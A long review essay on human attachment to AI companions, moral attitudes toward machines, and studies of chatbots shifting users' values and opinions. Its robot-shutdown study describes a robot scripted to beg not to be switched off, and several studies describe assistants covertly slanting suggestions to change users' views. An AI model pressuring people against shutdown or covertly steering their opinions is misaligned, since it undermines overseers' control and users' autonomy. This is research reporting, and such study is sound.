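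A bond with a particular companion best explains the evidence about the most devoted users, and the *Her* experiment is the strongest reason to think so. Not everyone who complained necessarily had such a bond. Some people on the forums missed a feature they had paid for, and a single post could easily express both kinds of loss.

### A bond, an attachment or an addiction

In psychology, "attachment" has a stricter meaning than in everyday talk about chatbots. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic requirements. An attachment figure is a safe haven, which gives a person comfort when distressed, and a secure base, which gives them the confidence to explore, as when a small child at a playground keeps looking back at a parent, then wanders a little further. People also try to stay close to an attachment figure and suffer when separated from it.

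The two withdrawals are good evidence of distress at separation, and users' accounts of being comforted are consistent with the companion serving as a safe haven. There is much less evidence that it serves as a secure base, meaning that people do more in the rest of their lives because they have the companion to return to. Lakhan calls this evidence tentative.

A critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, reached a similar conclusion. Dolan (2026) summarizes the findings in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*: people can form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

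Researchers sometimes confuse attachment with addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of emotional dependence, five of which used an addiction framework to study something closer to attachment. A questionnaire based on that framework may count missing an AI companion as withdrawal, and so classify someone who is only sad as addicted.

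Lakhan proposes separate measures for the strength of a bond, the person's ability to adapt, and any harm to their life. Someone might grieve when their AI companion changes but still sleep well, go to work and see friends. Someone else might stay up talking to theirs every night although they want to stop. The second person resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The first may fully endorse the relationship, and their grief isn't evidence against that. De Freitas also thinks that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

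### The same words from a human

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation in their own lives and got a sympathetic reply written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones after reading them.

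The effect held for long and short replies, for quick and delayed ones, and across different language models. Even among people who thought a human had replied, those who suspected that the human had used AI gave lower ratings. The poor impression could partly have caused the suspicion, since people who find a reply cold may guess that AI helped write it. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

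Bad writing can't be the explanation, because the writing was the same. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) even found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages written by other people. Learning that a message came from an AI reduced that feeling.

These results are compatible with the grief on Reddit. Participants in the label studies read replies from a source they had no history with, while Replika's users had often spent months with one companion. People can also value a chatbot and still prefer a human, as someone might who loves their chatbot but wishes they had a friend to call at two in the morning.

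Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on the nine studies, says in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) that "we want someone that actually shares our pain or shares our joy." She thinks an AI mimics this well but feels nothing. The results fit her explanation, since the label mattered more for replies that expressed shared feeling or care than for those that expressed understanding. If people merely assumed that machines write badly, they should have marked down every kind of reply.

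They may have missed another person's effort as well as a mind. Part of the value of a sympathetic letter is that a friend chose to spend twenty minutes writing it when they could have done something else. This would explain why people rated a human's reply lower when they suspected AI help. A person had still replied, but perhaps with less effort.

### Would you plug in?

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument that people care about more than how their lives feel. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person,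 which someone floating in a tank is not. And we want contact with a reality that people did not make.

A chatbot's sympathy can look like Nozick's experience machine, since it can make people feel cared for even though, if Perry is right, no one cares. Nozick's thought experiment keeps the experience the same and changes only what is real. The label studies don't quite test the same thing, because a label changes the experience too. People feel worse when they believe a reply came from an AI, so someone who thinks that only feelings matter can explain the result by saying that the label makes the message less pleasant.

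A closer test would ask people in advance whether they wanted a year of comforting messages written by an AI, which they would believe came from a friend. Anyone who refused, while accepting that they would never find out and that the messages would make them feel better, must value something besides the feeling. The finding that people choose humans for emotional engagement comes closer to this test because they choose before reading anything, but they may just expect to enjoy the human's reply more.

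People may also be reluctant to plug into Nozick's machine partly because they don't want to give up the life they have, which is a well-known weakness of his example. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the example by telling students that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. If people simply preferred reality, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave. Students who were told little about their life outside split roughly evenly, and most of those who were told they would be in prison wanted to stay.

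The same preference for the familiar could affect both kinds of evidence about chatbots. It could make someone who has never confided in an AI hesitate to start. It could also make someone who had used Replika for a year or two object when Luka removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023. Neither reaction is therefore a clean measure of how much a real mind is worth to them.

### A value or a prejudice

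Familiarity could weaken the label effect by correcting a mistaken belief, such as the belief that AI replies are generic, or by wearing down a value that rested on no mistake. A weaker effect would therefore not prove that it had been a prejudice all along. In an interview with Kane, DelViscio and colleagues, *Are AI chatbots making us less human?*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle discusses her book *Artificial Intimacy*, which argues that people who spend more and more time with imitations of warmth may forget what the real thing feels like. If she is right, the label effect could disappear because of that loss, and a survey would record only that people no longer minded.

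Asking what could change someone's mind would help more. If a person prefers human sympathy because they think only humans can express it well, reading a few dozen unlabelled replies from humans and AIs should be enough to change their preference. If it isn't, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation. Another person may prefer human sympathy because they want someone to feel for them. Better writing should make no difference to that preference, but good evidence that an AI really did feel something should make a large one. Someone who wouldn't be moved by either kind of evidence may still have a reason, such as wanting sympathy from someone who gave up time to offer it. If they can't find any reason they would stand by, prejudice is the best remaining description.

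## Moral assumptions exposed when people treat machines as minds

Someone who turns down a chatbot's sympathy because they think it feels nothing may still apologize after snapping at it. People's manners toward machines, and their reluctance to hurt them, often don't match their stated beliefs about machines. Either the behavior or the stated beliefs could be the better guide to their moral values.

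### Good manners toward a desktop computer

People will probably describe a lesson more kindly to the teacher than to a stranger. Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people are polite to computers in the same way. In the original experiment, published in 1994, a computer showed Stanford students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while ten who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5.

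The computer had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I". Reeves and Nass thought it could still trigger social behaviour because, for most of human history, anything that replied in words was a person. They thought language, interactivity and a human role such as teaching triggered this behaviour automatically, so people experienced with computers should respond the same way as novices.

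The effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups rated the computer 5.7. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", Reeves and Nass's theory.) Heyselaar suggests that people treat technology socially only while it is new. Participants used to cloud storage may instead have assumed that the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite in both rooms.

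Earlier research had already suggested that people don't treat computers entirely as they treat humans. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to impress an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and offer many more social cues. According to research reviewed in *The Embodied Hijack*, people ascribe beliefs and intentions even to systems they agree have none, especially when the system uses language and responds to what they do.

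### A robot that begs to stay on

Holding back from doing something to a machine because it objects means more than being polite to it, which takes no effort and commits people to very little. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) set up this situation with 85 people, nearly all of them students, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*.

An experimenter in another room chose lines from a script for Nao, a small humanoid robot, while participants believed they were helping to test an algorithm for it. Each participant spent about five minutes planning a week of activities with Nao and another five answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With roughly half of them, Nao acted sociably, joking about once eating a pizza as big as itself and referring back to earlier parts of the conversation as if it remembered them. With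 the others, it recorded each answer and moved on.

The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that the data needed time to save and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao stayed silent for 42 of them but told the other 43, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't (p < 0.001). Those who switched it off despite the plea hesitated for an average of 10 seconds, about twice as long as those who heard no plea. Nao's earlier sociability did not significantly affect the decision. People hesitated longest when the plea followed a businesslike interaction, about 14 seconds compared with 6 after a sociable one. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the businesslike robot, so some of that hesitation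 was probably confusion.

Of the 43 participants who heard the robot Nao beg not to be switched off, 30 switched it off and 13 left it on. Some of the 13 left it on because it had said it didn't want to be switched off, or because they felt sorry for it. Others were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of pressing the wrong thing. So at most 13 people acted out of moral concern, in a situation where leaving the robot on required no sacrifice.

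People show even less restraint when someone in authority tells them to hurt a machine. Horstmann and colleagues describe a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells people to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks, which are actually fake. All the participants gave the robot the maximum of 450 volts, though many were uncomfortable and felt compassion for it. In the version with a human victim that the researchers used for comparison, 40% gave the maximum. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled as they did it.

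Participants in these robot experiments may have been unsure what the machine could feel. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), 34 participants gave shocks to a virtual woman whenever she gave a wrong answer on a word test, and all of them knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three saw and heard her show increasing discomfort, protest that she had never agreed to this, and finally slump forward. The other 11 received only her answers, as text.

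All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 people in the other group stopped early, three of them skipping only the last shock. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. The larger group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 near the end, while the text group's rose at first and then fell back. Two people tried to help her by stressing the correct answers as they read them out.

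The woman in the text group never protested, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing and hearing someone from the effect of hearing them object. The results with Nao suggest that the objection matters a good deal, since the robot was equally visible to everyone.

### How many people think chatbots are conscious

The best-known figure comes from a study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, in which two-thirds of the people surveyed thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness (University of Waterloo, *Is AI conscious?*, 2024). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. Comșa's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the main result more cautiously, saying that a majority were willing to attribute some possibility of consciousness,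 which would include someone who thinks there is a 5% chance.

Other polls give a lower figure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that most people in these polls don't believe that current AI has experiences, but a sizable share are unsure or think it possible. The newest figures come from Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). This American non-profit has surveyed nationally representative samples five times since 2021, most recently 1,344 adults in November 2026. The table combines its figures with one on expected harm from Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). "Sentient" here means able to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain.

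| Americans who think that... | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| sentient AIs will be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |

Belief in sentient AI hardly changed during five years in which chatbots went from a curiosity to an everyday tool. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that about one in five respondents held this belief in the 2023 survey. The lack of change makes it less likely that using chatbots generally convinces people that chatbots are conscious, although a month of use did change such beliefs in one trial. Perhaps people who already saw a mind in ChatGPT talked to it more.

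Moral concern for sentient AIs fell, and support for giving them legal rights dropped from 38% in the 2023 survey to 31% in 2026. The questions were about AIs that *are* sentient, so doubts about today's chatbots shouldn't have affected the answers. The most likely reason is fear, since more people now expect such AIs to be harmful. The surveys can't prove this, because each one asked different people. But if fear is the reason, many Americans consider whether a being is a threat, as well as whether it can suffer, when deciding if it deserves respect.

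### "It seems conscious" and "it is conscious"

People who say in surveys that a chatbot is conscious may not all believe it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say this. Some people give the answer they think the researchers expect. A Replika fan might say it out of loyalty to other fans, or play along as one does with a character in a novel. Others treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without concluding that it is. Some do believe it, and a few may be deluded. A user can also sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it, which surveys don't detect because they record only what people report.

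Even a sincere "it seems conscious to me" describes the speaker's impression, while "it is conscious" makes a claim about the machine. *AI models as consciousness attributors* points out that the cues behind the impression may have nothing to do with whether the machine is conscious. In a survey it describes, self-reflection and emotional expression made a model seem more conscious than displays of knowledge did, though some people took the same cue as a sign that it was not conscious. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, references to a personal past and phrases such as "I might be wrong" also strengthen the impression.

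Some well-informed people have also suggested that AI systems are sentient or conscious. In 2022 a Google engineer declared that the company's LaMDA model was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an op-ed in May 2026 suggesting that Claude may be conscious.

Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious doesn't help settle the question. Developers train models on human writing, which is full of people describing their experiences, and then usually train them further to answer questions about their own consciousness neutrally. When Comșa asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, it said no, but because of this training, its answer is about as uninformative as a yes would have been. Most experts doubt that current AI is conscious and are less sure about future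 systems. Theories of consciousness also conflict, so a system can count as conscious under one but not another. Comșa concludes that researchers can't currently settle whether AI is conscious, but can study why people think it is.

### What the reactions might reveal

People may use behaviour to judge whether something is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,163 people judged AIs with different combinations of features. Having a body, helping others, making its own decisions and expressing emotion all made an AI seem more deserving of moral concern. The philosopher John Danaher defends such a test, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a machine consistently behaves like a being with moral status, we should treat it as having that status.

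But people might care about behaviour only because they take it as a sign of feeling. Studies reviewed in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) support this. Participants gave robots more moral consideration when researchers described the robots as able to feel, and were less willing to sacrifice entities they believed had emotions. If people care only about feeling, their concern should disappear once they are sure the behaviour is not evidence of it.

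Slater and colleagues' participants were sure the virtual woman wasn't real, yet their hearts still raced. This looks like a social reflex misfiring, as when someone on a glass floor high above a street knows that it will hold and still can't relax. Such a reflex is little evidence of what people think a virtual woman is owed, but it does reflect something about their values, because someone indifferent to human pain presumably wouldn't have reacted this way.

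People may also be protecting their own character. Someone could be certain that Nao feels nothing and still not want to be a person who hears begging and presses the button. Horstmann and colleagues don't list this among their participants' reasons. A respondent to the 2026 American survey came closer, saying that treating others fairly, "whether human, animal, or AI", makes for a more compassionate society.

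The reflex best explains the participants' stress in the laboratory, but it probably doesn't explain every decision to leave Nao on. Researchers could learn more by telling participants how the robot works and then giving them the choice again. Participants who then switched it off without hesitation would probably have been following a reflex or a false belief the first time. If others still left it on and could say why, they would be showing a value they endorse.

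### Does cruelty to machines spread to people?

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for being kind to beings to whom we owe nothing directly. He thought that people have no duties to animals because animals lack reason, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people. In his lectures on ethics, he imagines a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. In Kant's view, the man does not wrong the dog, but he damages a kindness in himself that he owes to other people. Kant illustrates the danger with William Hogarth's engravings, in which a boy who torments animals grows up to commit murder.

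This argument extends easily to machines because it applies even if the victim has no moral status, as long as abusing a machine is similar enough to abusing a person to build the same habits. The robot ethicist Kate Darling has suggested this about lifelike AI. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, names other writers who defend moral consideration for machines because of its effects on human character, and opponents who think such consideration could damage society.

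*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) shows that there is only weak evidence that cruelty toward machines carries over to people. In one study, people who were abusive toward robots also posted more abusive tweets. Kant's argument predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that some people are nasty to everyone, which the researchers preferred. In another study, people insulted an early chatbot called Jabberwacky more often and more viciously than they would insult a person, and they seemed aware that their words did no harm. Lima and Morisseau compare the worry to the older one about violent video games, which researchers have since largely reassessed. They take more seriously the worry that insulting a female-voiced assistant in front of others could make sexism seem normal to those listening.

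Swearing at Alexa also differs from hurting a dog, because anyone who hurts a dog has to get used to ignoring real pain. Someone convinced that Alexa feels nothing has no pain to ignore, and may just be getting better at telling people and machines apart. The argument works better for someone who hears a robot beg, feels sorry for it and learns to suppress that feeling, though the remedy in that case might be to build robots that don't beg.

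None of these studies followed people long enough to detect a slow change. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomized trial, scheduled for 2026, that will track people over several months to test whether using AI changes how they view, help or harm others. Without evidence of that kind, there is little reason to believe that insulting a chatbot makes anyone crueler.

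### Inner properties or relationships

Even if abusing a machine never affected another person, it might still wrong the machine. On the most common view, that depends on the machine's inner properties, above all sentience. A dog's pain counts because the dog feels it, and it would count just as much if nobody cared about the dog.

The philosopher David Gunkel objects that this test can't work, because philosophers disagree about which properties matter and nobody can observe another being's experience directly. With animals we at least have behaviour and a shared evolutionary history as evidence, but chatbots learned to talk about feelings by imitating us. Defenders can reply that a property may matter even when it is hard to detect. A doctor who can't tell whether an unresponsive patient is in pain may still give painkillers, because the pain would matter if the patient felt it. The philosopher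 Jeff Sebo similarly argues for extending moral concern as a precaution when a being's status is very uncertain.

Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh propose a relational view instead. Coeckelbergh argues that moral status grows out of social practices. A family names a dog, lets it on the sofa and buries it in the garden, and the dog comes to count as someone through that shared life, without anyone first checking whether it is sentient. The same could happen with a companion robot. The relational view describes quite well how people come to care about particular animals, and perhaps how Replika users came to grieve for their companions.

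The view that social practices determine what a being is owed faces a serious objection, because practices can be terrible. Slave societies gave enslaved people almost no standing, and if standing came only from such practices, it would be hard to explain why this was wrong. The recent surveys raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Americans became less willing to protect sentient AIs between 2021 and 2026, but that change would surely not make a sentient AI deserve less protection.

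A relational theorist can reply that people can criticize one practice from the standpoint of another, and that demanding proof of the right inner properties has a bad history. Slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were less rational or felt less pain. This is a fair warning about how people misuse such tests. But abolitionists could rebut those claims because they were false, and they were false because of facts about enslaved people that did not depend on anyone's attitude. The relational view is therefore more convincing as an account of how people come to recognize a moral patient than of what makes something one.

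### Making machines that evoke fitting emotions

Designers decide whether a robot begs, even though they can't settle this dispute. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that an AI should evoke emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status.

An AI system's design overshoots if it makes people care about the system more than is warranted. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a parent who buys luxury features for a chatbot companion instead of emergency dental care for their children. A design undershoots if it makes people care too little. In their example, an AI with the inner life of an adult human wants to live but can communicate only through a dull box that displays "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". A design can also evoke the wrong emotion. A company might build a sentient assistant that longs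 for rest but make it express delight at working 168 hours a week.

Telling users that a system isn't sentient isn't always enough, because they can read this on a label and still respond to the system's expressive face. Peters gives a real example of this kind of mixed message. Replika has a slogan about caring, but a help page states that it is not sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction, where people may cry over an AI companion as they would over a film character, as long as their ordinary attitudes return when the story ends.

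The policy also doesn't mean that developers should change the machine to match people's reactions to it. If players wrongly believe that the characters in a violent video game are suffering, it would be perverse to fix the mismatch by making the characters suffer.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy assumes developers can assess an AI's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that experts disagree, and answer that a system's design should convey that uncertainty. A model could explain why its moral standing is in doubt, and developers could give more features such as faces and voices to systems more likely to have moral standing.

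The research on cues suggests that this answer would be hard to apply in practice. Phrases like "I might be wrong" make a model seem more conscious, so a chatbot that discusses doubts about its own sentience may win more sympathy than one that flatly denies being sentient. Developers could test how much concern different wordings produce, but they would still have to decide how much is appropriate for a system that has, say, a one in fifty chance of feeling anything.

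## What a single conversation does to values and moral judgments

A conversation with a chatbot can reveal a reaction someone already had, such as guilt about insulting it. It can also leave people with priorities or moral judgments they didn't have before. Experiments have found such changes both when the chatbot argued for a position and when it only helped people think, even though arguing seems riskier.

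### Schwartz's circle of values

Rahman and colleagues measured priorities using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged nineteen values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The values form four groups, in this order around the circle: openness to change (such as independence and novelty), self-transcendence (care for others and fairness), conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-enhancement (achievement and power). Achievement is opposite care for others, and the person with the job offer faces roughly this conflict.

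Openness to change and self-enhancement also form the personal half of the circle, which concerns a person's own interests. Conservation and self-transcendence form the social half, which concerns relations with other people.

Schwartz's questionnaire describes people in short portraits and asks respondents how much they resemble each one, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Rahman and colleagues used 19 portraits at a time. Seven measured personal values and ten measured social ones. They left the other two out of the score because each belongs partly to two groups. The personal-versus-social score is the difference between two averages:

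personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each word in the formula stands for a person's average rating of the portraits in that group. Someone who averages 4.1 on the seven personal portraits and 4.5 on the ten social ones scores −0.4. A score of zero means the person gives both groups equal weight. Rating every portrait one point higher does not change the score.

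### Three chatbots that recommended nothing

The experiment had three rounds and 200 participants, all US adults. In each round, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice to the poster and filled in the questionnaire. One dilemma was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third came from a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just signed a lease two hours away.

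In the second round, the only one to involve AI, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything or settling the dilemma, and did not name any values in the instructions. Every chat opened with the same question about the main things to weigh. On the same screen, the other 50 participants read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the three models' summaries of information already in the dilemma.

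All four groups started slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the chats, personal focus rose more than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). All three chatbot groups ended on the personal side. On Schwartz's circle, the average change for each chatbot pointed within about 25 degrees of the middle of the personal half.

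Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Raw ratings for self-transcendence changed little, so participants didn't report caring much less about other people. Someone weighing the job offer would care about their partner about as much as before and more about their career.

By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08. About a third of the gap closed because the control group's score kept rising slowly, and the rest closed because the chatbot groups' scores fell back. The effect was brief, but that wouldn't help someone who signed the contract during the chat. The effect is also a problem for chatbots meant to help people articulate their values, because a value profile taken right after a chat may partly reflect what the chat brought to mind.

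The chats also influenced the wording of the advice people wrote. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the model's messages from that person's chat and from someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of words in the advice that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat. People were not copying the messages, since the longest shared run averaged fewer than two content words.

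Different people's advice did not become more alike. In a map of all 200 texts by meaning, the dilemma explained 81% of the variation, while the choice of chatbot or fixed text explained less than 1%. Participants' value profiles did not converge on one ranking either. The only sign of narrowing came in the third round, when people who had chatted differed less from one another in how sharply they distinguished between their values, but not in which values they ranked first.

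Rahman and colleagues estimate that, with 50 people per group, they could reliably detect a difference between two chatbots only if it was about 0.37 points or more. They could easily have missed a lasting effect half that size, or a real difference between Claude and Gemini. Each questionnaire also measured self-enhancement with only three portraits, although in a trial with 100 other people, the short versions matched the full questionnaire fairly well.

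The scores are also self-reports, and the researchers did not record which option participants recommended. Participants who rated achievement higher may also have told the poster to take the job, or their advice may not have changed. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, so the experiment can't show what happens when participants face a choice about their own career and partner.

It is also unclear why the shift went toward personal values. Rahman and colleagues suspect the models caused it, because earlier studies found that commercial chatbots lean toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. But the control group's text came from the same three models. If the models' leanings caused the shift, they must have done so mainly through what the models added in live conversation.

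The extra time could also explain the result. People who chatted spent between 12.4 and 13.7 minutes on the second round, while those who read spent 9.1 minutes. Each dilemma came from someone who wanted something for himself, and a few more minutes on his problem might have made his wishes more vivid even without an AI. A group that discussed the dilemma with another person, or wrote notes about it, for the same length of time would help separate these explanations.

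### Choosing what to emphasize

There is direct evidence that a chatbot can change people's views through emphasis alone, without recommending anything. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans each discussed the US defence budget with one of three chatbots, which all used the same accurate facts. One emphasised what the money could do for education and healthcare, another framed the facts in favour of spending more, and the third stayed neutral. Compared with participants who talked to the neutral chatbot, those who talked to the first wanted lower defence spending, and those who talked to the second wanted higher spending.

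The framing also made some people more committed to their original position, including about a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts and over half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. A chatbot may therefore have more influence when it appeals to values that the person already holds. But the experiment was exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not complete it. If some of them left because they disliked their chatbot's slant, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

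Emphasis could have worked the same way in Rahman and colleagues' experiment without anyone intending it. A model that asked two follow-up questions about the new salary and one about the partner would have kept the participant thinking about the salary for longer. The researchers did not test whether chats with more of this emphasis produced larger shifts.

### Writing alongside a model with opinions

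AI can also influence people's views through their own writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to praise social media in one group and criticize it in the other, without telling participants.

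People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to take its side in their writing. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

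Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post leaned toward the assistant's view. The effect on the writing was largest among people who rushed, so some paid participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but that probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Participants also weren't obviously trying to please the researchers, since only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

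Posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence. If new arguments in the suggestions were the main cause, the posts should have shifted gradually as the arguments added up, though some participants may still have learned one. Jakesch and colleagues think self-perception explains part of the effect. According to this theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. Someone who has just praised social media in writing may conclude that they like it.

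Self-perception could also have contributed to the shift in values in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, since participants rated their values just after writing advice that included some words from the chat. But participants who borrowed more wording did not shift more, which counts against borrowed wording as the main cause.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci with several of the same researchers. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. One group wrote alone, another wrote with an assistant that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Writing with the assistant shifted attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and by more than reading the list first did.

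New information therefore can't explain the whole effect, unless people only skimmed the list. Rahman and colleagues likewise found a larger shift among people who chatted than among people who read. Neither experiment can show whether taking part had the larger effect because people produced their own words or because they paid more attention.

About 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes still shifted, so they can't have inferred their opinions from sentences the AI had written for them. The suggestions may have influenced what they wrote themselves, or kept one side's arguments in their minds as they wrote. Williams-Ceci mentions both possibilities and a third, cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their opinions to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between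 these explanations.

The 1,097 participants in the second experiment gave their opinions weeks in advance on subjects such as fracking or the death penalty, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed. Again, the attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant shifted toward its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

Warning people before or after they wrote made no difference. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says that "nothing helped". One reason may be that people didn't think the warning applied to what they were seeing. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI,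 but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports that labels on flattering chatbots changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

Wording borrowed from AI can also misrepresent people whose opinions haven't changed. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), AI help made writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds. Of the distortions the researchers observed, writers were least willing to accept these two.

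### Advice about moral dilemmas

Chatbots also give moral advice directly, and early versions did so inconsistently. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for or against the sacrifice depending on the wording.

The researchers then showed one of these answers to people in the United States and asked them to judge a trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, they would have to push a large stranger into its path. In both versions, people who read advice in favour of the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read advice against it. Attributing the advice to a moral adviser instead of ChatGPT made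 almost no difference.

Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Each person was randomly assigned their advice, so the judgments they would have made without it should have been about the same in every group. But the judgments people thought they would have made still tended to agree with the advice they had read. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention.

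Everyone in that experiment read advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the test in Japan with a comparison group that received no advice. Advice changed judgments in the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma, perhaps because pushing someone to their death provokes stronger feelings.

That protection may not be reliable. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged the dilemmas and then read a model's argument against their answer. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma, a difference that could be due to chance.

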